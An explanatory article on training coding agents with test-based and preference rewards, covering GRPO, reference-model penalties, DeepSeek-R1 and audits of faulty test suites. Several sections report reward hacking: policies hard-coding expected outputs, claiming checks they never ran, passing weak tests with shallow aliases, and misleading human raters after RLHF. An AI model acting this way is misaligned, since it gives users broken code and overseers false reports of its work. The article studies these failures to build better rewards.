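# Combining test-based rewards and preference rewards in training coding assistants

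## How rewards train a coding assistant

A coding assistant is a language model that writes, changes and explains software at a user's request. Many now work as coding agents, which read files, edit code and run commands over many steps to finish a programming task. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely.

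Coding agents can be trained with two kinds of reward. A test reward comes from running the finished code against tests, and is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A preference reward estimates how well people would like the output. The estimate may come from people, a model that has learned from their choices, or a model that applies written criteria. Developers have reasons to want both rewards, since code that passes every test can still be very hard to maintain, and a clear explanation can accompany code that does not work.

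### The order of training

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text and code. This gives it broad knowledge but does not train it to answer requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by applying the same next-token training to example requests with good answers.

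Reinforcement learning follows, in two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running the code. The name comes from the work on Tülu 3, an open model, in autumn 2024. Lambert uses Tülu 3's training to show the classic order: fine-tuning on about a million examples, training on about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts.

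Laboratories now follow that order less strictly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a pipeline that goes through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice. Several laboratories now train separate specialist models and merge them at the end by on-policy distillation, in which a model generates its own attempts and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, describes a fairly simple sequence for training a coding agent. Cursor took the open model Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on a mix of mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning.

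### What a rollout contains

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next output based on everything that has happened so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. When developers train a chatbot, a rollout is typically one prompt and one reply, but a coding agent's rollout alternates many times between actions and tool outputs. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, a rollout starts with a prompt and a codebase in an isolated container. The policy takes an action, which contains one or more tool calls (such as reading a file, replacing lines or running a command), and receives the tools' output. It then chooses its next action based on the prompt and all earlier actions and outputs. When it stops, the final state of the codebase is the result, and the reward follows.

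These attempts are long. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in real repositories, the model in Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) took a median of 150 steps before their reinforcement learning run and 98 after it. The attempts are also expensive to host because each one needs its own modifiable software environment, which, as *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the training system must prepare and later reset.

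Much of the text in a rollout, such as error messages and file listings, comes from tools rather than the model. Training the model to predict this text would teach it nothing about what to do, so Mehta and colleagues leave it out of the calculation and apply the reward only to tokens the model generated.

### Two rewards for one bug report

In an invented example, a user reports that a calendar program crashes when exporting an empty calendar. The policy searches the program's repository for the export code, finds a line that reads the first event without checking that there is one, adds a check, runs the repository's tests and writes the user a short message.

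To compute the test reward, an evaluator runs two groups of tests on the final code. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the fault is fixed. Here, one such test exports an empty calendar and checks that the file contains only a header row. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after a correct fix, and check that features that already worked still do, such as exporting a calendar with a hundred events. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In *CodeLift* (2026), the agent can inspect and run the repository's existing tests but cannot access the additional grading tests, which stay in the evaluator.

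Many such tasks come from real projects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a pipeline that starts from a merged pull request, which is a proposed code change that a project has accepted. The pipeline separates the repair from the tests that came with it and restores the repository to its broken state. It uses the tests as a check only if they fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

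Suppose two rollouts both stop the crash. Change A adds a two-line check where the fault is, and its message gives the cause and lists the tests the agent ran. Change B wraps the whole export command in a handler that catches every error and writes a header row, and its message is just "Fixed". Both earn a test reward of 1. Most reviewers would prefer A, because B will hide the next fault as well as this one. A preference reward is meant to capture that difference. It can score the change, the message, or both. Cursor's training of Composer 2 included separate rewards for coding style and communication.

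One common source of preference rewards is a reward model: a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a request and an output into a single number, r. People find it easier to choose between two outputs than to give either one a consistent mark, so the training data usually consists of pairs. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

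P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model scores change A at 1.5 and change B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a reviewer picks A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the reviewer's choice by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reviewer picked A and 1.31 if the reviewer picked B, so a less likely choice changes the scores more.

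The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same 73%. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero. It ranks outputs for the same request but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. Passing a test has a fixed but narrow meaning, which is that the code did what that test checks.

The choices can also come from a language model instead of people. To train the reward model that scored helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had an earlier language model compare each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs for which the average result was clear. Another option is a rubric judge, a language model that scores an output against a written list of criteria and so needs no pairs.

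### From rewards to updates

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the task was. The algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, handles this by comparison. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each rollout's reward becomes an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it did than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

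Suppose the policy tries to fix the calendar bug four times and two attempts pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The passing attempts get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the failing ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing attempts and lowers it for those in the failing ones. A success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If only one of the four attempts had passed, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each failure about −0.58.

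Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). If a passing attempt wasted twenty steps in the wrong file, training reinforces those steps along with the good ones, and only comparison over many rollouts can separate the two. The algorithm also limits the size of each update. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and ignores any further gain once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20%, once the probability of a token in a passing rollout has risen by a fifth, raising it further brings no more gain from that batch.

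If all the rollouts in a group pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. This happens often on hard tasks. Mehta and colleagues calculate that with eight rollouts per group, 43% of groups give no signal when each rollout has a 10% chance of passing, and 66% give none when the chance is 5%. They therefore give partial credit for the fraction of requested checks that a rollout satisfies.

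The reward in the formula does not have to come from tests. *DeepSeekMath* presents the group comparison as a good match for reward models because they also learn from comparisons between outputs for the same question. A developer can use a preference score instead, or add the two rewards together, although dividing by the standard deviation causes problems when several rewards are summed.

### Keeping the policy near its starting point

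The policy begins reinforcement learning with abilities that took most of the training effort to build, and a reward that covers a few qualities can damage the rest. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference model, most often a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after fine-tuning:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. To estimate the divergence, one samples outputs from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to that of the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. If the policy gives a line a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the logarithm is 0.69. If the reference model gives it 0.0006, the logarithm is 6.9. The penalty is therefore small for modest shifts among plausible outputs and large for outputs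 that the reference model would almost never produce. Wang and colleagues describe the reference model as an anchor because strange outputs that happen to score well tend to be among those it would almost never produce.

According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use the penalty as of 2026, but many RLVR runs have dropped it because their rewards are harder to over-optimise and longer runs benefit from room to explore. Mehta and colleagues train on tests without a penalty. Cursor keeps one for Composer 2, whose reward covers style and communication as well as correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* uses a weak penalty, with a β of only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which limits how fast the policy drifts more than how far it drifts in total.

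### Why a reward is only an approximation

The penalty guards against reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without serving the reward's purpose. On the calendar bug, a policy could hack the test reward by writing code that recognises the test's input and prints the expected header. It could hack a preference reward by writing a message that describes careful checks it never ran.

*The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that the check accepts. The opposite error is the false negative, a correct solution that the check rejects. Both errors directly affect the advantages. If one of the two passing rollouts in the example above had cheated, it would still have received +1, the same as the genuine fix.

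Better tests reduce these errors, but the Qwen team argues that no check can remove them, because each check is a stand-in for what the user wants, and users do not fully state what they want. Often they cannot until a wrong result shows them what they left out. The calendar report did not specify what an empty export should produce. A header row is reasonable, and so is a warning with no file, but the hidden test accepts only the header row. Real requests leave many such details unstated. In the benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description is 390 characters, versus 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it was compared with, even though the median change is far larger.

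The Qwen team also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. This is the less pressing part of the argument, because a developer only needs a check that works on the programs agents actually write. Even a perfect check would still need somebody to specify what the program should do.

Training makes the gap between a reward and what users want matter more. A test suite that misjudges one solution in a hundred may be good enough to measure a finished model, but a policy that makes thousands of attempts will find solutions the suite wrongly passes, and the algorithm will reinforce them. The Qwen team calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation. "Inevitable" may be too strong for any particular run, since closer monitoring made hacked solutions rare in the team's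 own experiments. It is hard to dispute that a gap exists, though, and it differs from one kind of reward to another. In the team's comparison, tests are easy to run and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what users want. Language-model judges assess more of it, but a stronger policy can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers judge what users want well and are hard to fool, but they cannot read millions of rollouts.

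## Why coding agents moved from preference scores to test results

Developers of general chatbots, which laboratories trained by RLHF from 2022 on, for the most part started with human preferences and turned to tests later. In code research, however, researchers were already training small models on test results by the summer of 2022, and the open question was whether a learned score could improve on them. DeepSeek gave opposite answers to that question in reports published within seven months of each other.

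### Test feedback before 2024

In the early 2020s, developers usually fine-tuned code models to reproduce reference solutions token by token. This favors a program that closely resembles the reference but fails because of one wrong comparison sign over a correct program with a different structure. To address this, *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a Salesforce project, used tests in training. Its reward had four levels: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that ran but failed a test, and +1.0 for one that passed every test.

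Training compared each reward with a baseline, the reward for the program that the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. If the baseline program crashes (−0.6) and a sampled program runs but fails a test (−0.3), the difference is −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training reinforces the sampled program even though it fails. Removing the baseline hurt results more than any other change to the reward, because training then penalized every imperfect program, including those that improved on the model's usual output. The tests determined the direction of each update, but a learned scorer influenced its size. This scorer, a smaller model called the critic, learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would get, and its predictions at each token set how strongly training changed that token's probability.

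The full method also used example tests to select and repair programs when answering. It solved 2.69% of the problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming exercises and contest problems, on the first try. A fine-tuned GPT-J, almost eight times as large, solved 1.82%. When success is that rare, a plain pass-or-fail reward gives almost no signal, which helps explain the intermediate reward levels. Le and colleagues also warned of a form of reward hacking in which a model might occasionally hard-code the expected answers on a simpler benchmark whose prompts include the tests.

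Critics of this approach pointed out that *CodeRL* learned from programs collected in advance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, a project at Tencent, had the model write new programs throughout training. When an error message pointed to a particular line, they penalised only the tokens in that line. They also gave partial credit:

reward = −0.3 + 1.3 × (share of tests passed)

A program that passes seven of ten tests earns a reward of 0.61 under this formula. Part of Liu and colleagues' argument for generating programs continuously was that unit tests cost very little to run, whereas fresh human feedback is expensive.

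### DeepSeek's change of course

*DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (June 2024), DeepSeek's report on an open code model, describes a reward model trained on compiler feedback, meaning the results of compiling programs and running them on tests. DeepSeek preferred this learned score to the raw results. Training against the reward model worked better than training on the raw results on its in-house sets of LeetCode problems, short exercises like those used in job interviews.

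The argument for training a reward model on test results, instead of using the results directly as the reward, is that some problems have too few tests. If a problem has only three, a wrong program may pass them all and be rewarded as correct. A reward model that has learned from thousands of other problems may still give that program a low score, because it resembles programs that failed better tests. The reward model estimates correctness, so DeepSeek was choosing between two ways of using test results, neither of which involved human preferences.

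By January 2025 DeepSeek had reversed its choice. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using rule-based rewards and no neural reward model for all reasoning tasks, including code, where the rewards came from tests. DeepSeek explains that it had seen policies hack neural reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining those models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline.

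DeepSeek was also able to build better tests by then. The official tests for many contest problems are not public, so it had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. It discarded tests that gave wrong results on submissions known to be correct, then selected tests that caught submissions known to be wrong. Better tests reduce the problem that the 2024 reward model was meant to solve. This may help explain the reversal, though DeepSeek does not give it as a reason.

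### How DeepSeek-R1 used both rewards

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning, using only rule-based rewards. These gave equal weight to correct results and a required layout. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, the model finished ahead of about 80% of human participants. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

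DeepSeek built R1 to fix this. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran a first stage of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. The first reinforcement learning stage added a reward for consistent language, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, this reward kept the language stable but slightly lowered the score on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find the result easier to read.

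DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. For each general prompt, the reward came from one of two models, which scored either helpfulness or safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on the 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, keeping preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset to discourage a bias towards long answers. This model scored only the final summary, so that the reward would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model was trained on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines, and it scored each response individually, including the reasoning. Coding and mathematics prompts kept their rule-based rewards throughout.

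Scores from four points in the process show what each stage added. Codeforces and LiveCodeBench measure success on contest problems. In AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, a language model judges which of two answers is better.

| Benchmark | First fine-tuning | First reinforcement learning | Second fine-tuning | Second reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
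| LiveCodeBench (%) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (%) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first stage of reinforcement learning, which used no preference model, improved both coding scores and had mixed effects on the judged benchmarks. The second stage raised the judged benchmarks by 25.5 and 16.7 points. A short period of preference training seems to have been enough to produce these large gains. Coding also improved in the second stage, but the table shows only the combined effect of 1,300 steps without preference rewards and 400 steps with them, so earlier gains could hide a coding loss in the last 400 steps.

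Training with preference rewards may reduce coding performance. DeepSeek found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In a plot in its supplementary material, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

### Reliability under long training

DeepSeek presents this plot as an example of reward hacking, but the plot does not establish that. Evidence of hacking would be answers that scored higher with the helpfulness model but that people liked no better, and Codeforces measures programming skill, not what people like. The helpfulness model learned only from questions that did not call for complex reasoning, and a policy that trains on such questions may lose some of its programming skill even if its answers to them improve. In both cases, a long period of training on a general preference score can damage the ability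 that matters most to a developer of coding agents. A better reward model would reduce hacking, while mixing in more coding tasks would reduce this loss of skill.

*ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of learned scores with direct test results. It trains each of three starting models in two ways, once with the usual pass or fail on the tests as the reward and once with a reward from a learned model. That reward model had itself learned from tests, using about 300,000 pairs of programs in which one had passed a much larger share of its tests than the other. The scores below are averages over several coding benchmarks.

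| Starting model | Before training | Trained on reward model | Trained on test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

For the two models that were already fine-tuned, the differences are small and point in opposite directions. The clear gap is in the last row, where training started from a base model. There, the reward model made some results worse. The LiveCodeBench score fell from 28.7 to 25.7 with the reward model, but only to 28.5 with test results.

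Zeng and colleagues suggest reward hacking as the cause but did not test for it. Alternatively, the reward model may have been inaccurate because it was trained on programs written by the fine-tuned coder model in the second row, and a base model writes differently. Tests avoid this problem because they run the program and need no training on similar ones. The experiment is weak evidence about heavy optimisation, however, because the run from the base model lasted only 80 steps, and the advantage that DeepSeek claims for rules should grow with longer training.

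Both rewards in this comparison were derived from tests. Zeng and colleagues also tested, without reinforcement learning, reward models trained on general preferences. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a reward model selected one. Llama's default answer averaged 40.9 across the benchmarks. The averages were 37.3, 41.1 and 42.5 with three highly ranked general reward models, and 47.7 with the reward model trained on test results.

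The general preference models could barely distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones even when no policy had been trained to exploit them, which is a more basic problem than hacking. Newer scorers built for code may do better, but in early 2025 a developer who wanted working programs had little reason to use a general preference score as the main reward.

### Cost

People could not have graded every attempt at this scale. At one minute each, the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training would have taken almost 89,000 hours to grade. RLHF avoids this by using a reward model, so the effort that tests require should be compared with the effort of collecting judgments, training a reward model and keeping it accurate. DeepSeek's complaint about retraining concerns the last of these. As the policy changes, its outputs become less like those the reward model was trained on, whereas a test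 can stay the same throughout.

Earlier datasets relied on experts to write the tests, which kept the datasets small. Zeng and colleagues automated this by having GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, rewrite about 124,000 programming questions and write around 20 tests for each. They then had a stronger code model solve each question and deleted every test its solution failed. Dropping questions with fewer than five remaining tests left about 89,000 questions, with an average of 16 tests each. This filter can also remove a correct test if the solution is wrong, but it makes test rewards affordable for a university group.

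These figures are for short, self-contained problems. The cost advantage shrinks when a coding agent works on a whole repository, because the environments are expensive and the test suites are large. DeepSeek listed as a limitation of R1 that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the evaluations took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software repositories, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its earlier model. The Codeforces rating rose from 1134 for V3 to 2029 for R1. DeepSeek said it would address the limitation in later versions, either by fine-tuning on successful attempts or by running evaluations in the background during training.

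This is the closest that published accounts of that period come to a regret, and it concerns too little test-based training on realistic tasks. It also weakens cost as an explanation. A single pass through a reward model may well be cheaper than setting up a repository and running its tests, but developers of coding agents now pay for those environments, which suggests that reliability matters more to them than the cost of each score.

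### What raters can judge

Preference rewards also depend on raters recognising good code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains for the approval of raters with limited time. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they based a substitute on a pilot study, in which evaluators mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. They therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

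The researchers used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on APPS problems. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers determined true correctness with the full test suites, which average 34 tests per problem.

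After training, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems where the programs from before and after training were both wrong, they accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the extra errors. The later incorrect programs were harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators relied on simple tests instead, which the incorrect programs often passed.

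The training reward in this experiment came from only two easy tests. In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing every test. Correctness then improved, and false approvals rose much less. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a shallow check is a bad training target, whether a person in a hurry or a test does the checking, than that tests are better than preferences.

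The size of the effect is also in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that is hard to read. When they fixed similar faults in one of the original study's question-answering experiments and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the sign of reward hacking disappeared. They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human evaluation, so the programming result is weakened but not refuted. It was already fragile because it rests on ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

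The error rate before training does not depend on any of these faults. People who knew Python, had ten minutes and could run the code still misjudged 31% of short programs. Raters would probably do worse when a coding agent changes several files in a repository they have never seen, although this experiment did not test that.

### Room to exceed the rater

A reward model trained on people's choices can learn only from distinctions that show up in those choices. If raters find two programs equally convincing but only one works, their choices don't show which one, whereas a test-based reward can favor the working program. Wen and colleagues saw a small example of this in the runs where they rewarded true correctness. More outputs became correct across the programming and question-answering tasks, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell, so a reward based on their approval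 would have missed most of the improvement.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first fine-tuning it on examples of human reasoning because it suspected they would keep the model from finding better methods. The evidence is mixed. After fine-tuning on a small set of readable examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the set. But its Codeforces rating was higher, at 1534 against 1444. The final R1, which had started from those examples, beat R1-Zero on every coding benchmark in the report, so the examples did not limit its programming in any lasting way.

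R1 finished ahead of 96.3% of participants on Codeforces, so test rewards can train a policy to program better than most people who might rate its work. Preference rewards might also have reached that level, because recognising a good program is often easier than writing one, and raters can therefore reward work that is somewhat better than their own. Test rewards have a limit too, because a task gives no more training signal once every attempt at it passes, even if one of the passing solutions is far better than the others.

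## How a test reward is built, and where its verdict is wrong

Training a coding agent on test results requires thousands of tasks with tests. Many of these tests come from software projects, whose programmers wrote them to confirm a fix they had already made. Such tests can pass a wrong solution or fail a correct one, and training then reinforces the wrong solution or discourages the correct one.

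### From a merged change to a training task

Suppose the maintainers of the calendar program have merged a pull request that fixes the crash on empty calendars and links to the user's report. The Qwen team's pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* splits the pull request into a fix patch, which contains the two-line check, and a test patch, which contains the new test for empty calendars. It puts the unrepaired repository in a container with the libraries the program needs. One script in the container runs the tests, and its result, pass or fail, is the reward.

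The script has to fail with only the test patch in place and pass with both patches. If either run gives the wrong result, perhaps because a library is missing, a language-model agent repairs the script and tries again. The Qwen team also deletes commits later than the pull request from the repository's history, since they may reveal the fix, and cuts off network access for tasks that don't need it.

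If a task remains after these steps, its tests fail one broken program and pass one repaired program. The policy will write thousands of other programs, and nobody has yet checked whether the tests classify those correctly.

The supply of suitable pull requests is limited, so developers also create synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method called feature deletion, in which an agent receives a codebase with a large set of tests and removes a feature while keeping the rest working. The policy then has to reimplement the feature, and the tests for that feature supply the reward. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, partly because the policy had begun to solve most of its training problems.

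Xiaomi's *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use existing tests. An agent removes a working feature from a codebase, describes what the feature did, and runs the original code to determine the correct results for the new tests. An agent then reviews every test for requirements that are missing from the description. For example, if the description specifies an error type but no message, the test may check only the type. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two that lack the feature and pass in the four that contain the original code. Repeating the runs exposes tests with inconsistent results. After further filtering, this produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages.

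### What errors do to the training signal

Let a be the false-positive rate, the probability that the tests pass a wrong solution, and b the false-negative rate, the probability that they fail a correct one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that if both rates are the same for every solution, then

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × correctness

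where correctness is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong solution earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. The policy learns from the difference between them, which is 1 − a − b. Every attempt receives the a at the front of the formula, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

If a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the tests pass 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A policy that solves a task in 25% of its attempts then has an expected pass rate of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5%. This is close to the true 25% only because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. Wrong solutions account for 7.5 of the 27.5 points, so more than a quarter of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

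Training nevertheless moves in the right direction. In a large group, the standard deviation of these rewards is 0.4465, which gives correct solutions an average advantage of (0.8 − 0.275) / 0.4465 = +1.18 and wrong ones (0.1 − 0.275) / 0.4465 = −0.39. With perfect tests, these advantages would be +1.73 and −0.58, so the errors reduce the signal to about two-thirds. The signal would disappear only if a + b = 1 and reverse only if a + b > 1.

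Suppose the tests make just as many errors, but all the false positives come from one shortcut that appears in 7.5% of attempts and always passes. The error rates, mean and standard deviation are the same as before. The shortcut always gets a reward of 1, while the tests reject a genuine fix one time in five. The shortcut's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.275) / 0.4465 = +1.62, compared with +1.18 on average for a genuine fix, so training reinforces the shortcut more strongly. As the shortcut becomes more common, the false-positive rate rises, and the formula's assumption of a constant rate no longer holds.

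*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, uses the terms "random" and "systematic" for this distinction. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the solution, such as its format. A policy can learn to produce that property, but it has nothing to learn from a random error.

Experiments suggest that training can tolerate some random errors in test results. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and, with a fixed probability, reversed every test result in a group of attempts. Without errors, the model scored about 89% on other problems late in training. The average loss stayed within 1 percentage point with errors in up to 20% of groups and was about 2 points at 30%. From 40%, the score dropped clearly. The small losses are uncertain, because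 the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors in single attempts seemed to do more harm than errors in whole groups. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, although the lower figure is based on only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular kind of wrong program could pass reliably. Cai and colleagues tested the more dangerous case in mathematics, using a simulated checker that always gave the same answer the same verdict. It accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Even for the worst formats, the formula leaves a positive signal of 1 − 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.35, but the model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. Two methods that adjust the updates for estimated error rates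 raised it to more than 31%. The experiment used one small model and artificial errors, but it shows that an average error rate can be a poor guide to how training will turn out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites similar experiments in arithmetic, in which systematic false positives caused training to collapse while random ones did not.

### How many tasks have faulty tests

The usual check on a training task is that its tests fail before the fix and pass after it. In *Arctic-SWE*, a project led by the data company Snowflake, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tasks that pass this check still reward wrong solutions. Of 21,099 tasks from three public datasets, 17,861 passed the check. For each of these, they gave a language-model agent the true fix, the tests and a command line. The agent wrote plausible but wrong solutions and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 of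 the 17,861 tasks (30%), a wrong solution earned the full reward.

Snowflake gives the example of an issue in a Python library. The task is to rename the class EnumMeta to EnumType, to match a new version of Python. The tests only check that a program can import something called EnumType. One line that makes the new name an alias for the old one passes all 20 tests, even though the class keeps its old name.

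The 30% figure is the share of tasks on which an agent looking for a hole in the tests found at least one. It differs from the false-positive rate a in the formula, which is the share of the policy's own wrong solutions that pass. On many of those tasks, the policy may rarely write a wrong solution that passes, although it may still find one over many attempts.

The audit also found 1,233 tasks whose tests demanded something the issue never mentioned, so a policy could do exactly what the issue requested and still fail. The agent repaired these by rewriting the issue. Another 4,028 tasks had tests that were too strict or checked the wrong thing, and on 926 the project's own fix did not solve the issue. Only 7,500 tasks remained, including those with rewritten issues. A language model decided which solutions counted as wrong, so these numbers also contain errors. However, the agent had to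 run its wrong solutions and could not judge a test suite weak just by reading it.

Training experiments are a better test of whether these faults matter. Snowflake trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the 7,500 selected tasks and, separately, on 7,500 tasks that had passed the usual check but failed the audit, with the same mix of datasets. On tasks outside the training data, the model trained on the selected tasks scored higher in all five comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

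In another experiment, Snowflake changed only the tests. The agent strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks where wrong solutions had passed, and the team trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. After 250 steps, the model with the original tests passed every attempt on 40.9% of its training tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model with the stronger tests. But the model with the stronger tests did better on new tasks in every comparison. Snowflake concludes that the extra 11.9 points were not real successes. Some of the stronger tests may also reject correct solutions, which would widen the gap, but that would not explain why the model trained with them did better on new tasks.

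The Qwen team looked for the same faults with a quality judge, an agent that inspects a task's repository, instruction and tests. It assesses whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the instruction requests. Some of the tasks it had to recognise were hopeless because their instructions consisted of a few words or referred to a private Slack discussion, or because their tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Compared with human labels, the judge's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for clarity was above 90 in every configuration. Its score for the match between tests and instruction was only 75 to 81, because it had to work out from source code what the tests covered. The judge did best when it could also see the true fix.

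Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Developers often look for hard tasks once a policy has mastered the easy ones, so they may select tasks that look very hard only because their tests are impossible to pass. Removing the faulty tasks improved reinforcement learning results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

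In *CodeMidas*, Ye and colleagues found that training on 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results on all three benchmarks than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones. To filter the tasks, they had an agent attempt each one four times, and a reviewer compared the test results with its own judgment of the solutions. They rejected any task on which the reviewer found a false positive or false negative caused by the tests. The comparison does not isolate the effect of better tests, because the unfiltered tasks had not gone through other cleaning steps either, such as removing leftover files and dropping tasks that always passed or always failed.

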